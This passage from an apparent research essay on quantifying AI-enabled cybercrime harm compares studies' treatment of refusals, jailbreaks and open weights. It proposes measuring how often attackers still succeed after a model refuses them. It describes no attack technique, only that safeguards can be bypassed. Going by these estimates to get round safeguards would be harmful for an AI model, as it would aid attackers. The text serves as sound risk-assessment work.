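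Halstead and Righetti's 90% intervals for expected damage from the first major worm have upper bounds ten to a hundred times their lower bounds. The estimates also depended on how the question was asked. When asked directly about all worm damage in 2026 without further AI progress, the median expert expected about $15 billion and the median superforecaster $10 billion. Damage since 2009 suggests roughly $1 billion a year, so Halstead and Righetti consider those answers implausible and rely more on their other methods.

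A commenter on the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* questioned whether estimating an attack step by step is more accurate than asking experts for the total. The commenter added that more attackers appear when an attack is profitable, and that victims spend more on defence when they lose too much. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they model attackers in far more detail than defenders.

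### Where refusals enter these models

Both SaferAI studies assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, which amounts to setting *c* to zero. The larger one suggests multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but leaves this factor out because jailbreaks still worked on leading models.

Anterola and colleagues do include a factor for how a developer releases an AI model. They set it to 1 for ordinary public access, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights. This factor covers part of what *c* and *s* cover together. But they chose the values as illustrations, and they say this part of their model has the weakest evidence.

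Halstead and Righetti come closest to addressing the question by asking their respondents about safeguards. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that a closed model with refusals and jailbreak protection would carry less risk than an open-weight model without them. Respondents disagreed widely about how much less, and generally expected the safeguards to affect mainly unskilled attackers. But the comparison doesn't include a closed model that refuses nothing, so we can't tell from the answers how much of the benefit comes from refusals and how much from keeping the weights private.

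None of these models divides harm by whether a flaw was public, patched or unknown, so they can't supply *w* either. SaferAI sorts attacks by attacker, target and method. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also links the steps of an attack in a network of probabilities, and uses phishing as its case study.

### Data and guesses

The inputs differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

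| Input | Available data | What people still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Surveys of victims, scaled up to the world | The amount, within about a factor of ten |
| Share of each kind (*w*) | Counts of exploited flaws, damage from famous attacks | Next year's shares, and the size of the largest attack |
| Share refused (*c*) | Refusal rates on test requests | How much harm those requests represent, and what attackers do after a refusal |
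| Share that goes ahead (*s*) | The delay before open-weight models catch up, a few documented cases | Almost everything else |
| Malicious share of requests | Developers' private records | The figure itself, for anyone outside the companies |

The total cost of cybercrime is the best-supported figure in the calculation. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that, so counting only complaints would miss most of the cost. Multiplying the $500 billion by the 17% from the example would be a mistake, because the total covers all cybercrime, including attacks that exploit no flaw, and about $100 billion of it is spending on defence.

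Nobody knows how much of this harm involves AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete figures even for AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. There is no record of the most extreme attacks, so anyone who includes them in *w* has to rely on judgement. For example, GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a study of catastrophic attacks on the US power grid, defined as blackouts affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. Such an attack would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

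The most useful number to measure next is *s*, because it can change the ranking and has the least evidence behind it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, tests the related question of how access to AI affects attackers below expert level. Measuring *s* would require one more group of participants, who get a model that refuses their requests and are free to use any other tool they can find. Researchers could then measure how many of them still complete the attack and how much longer they take.
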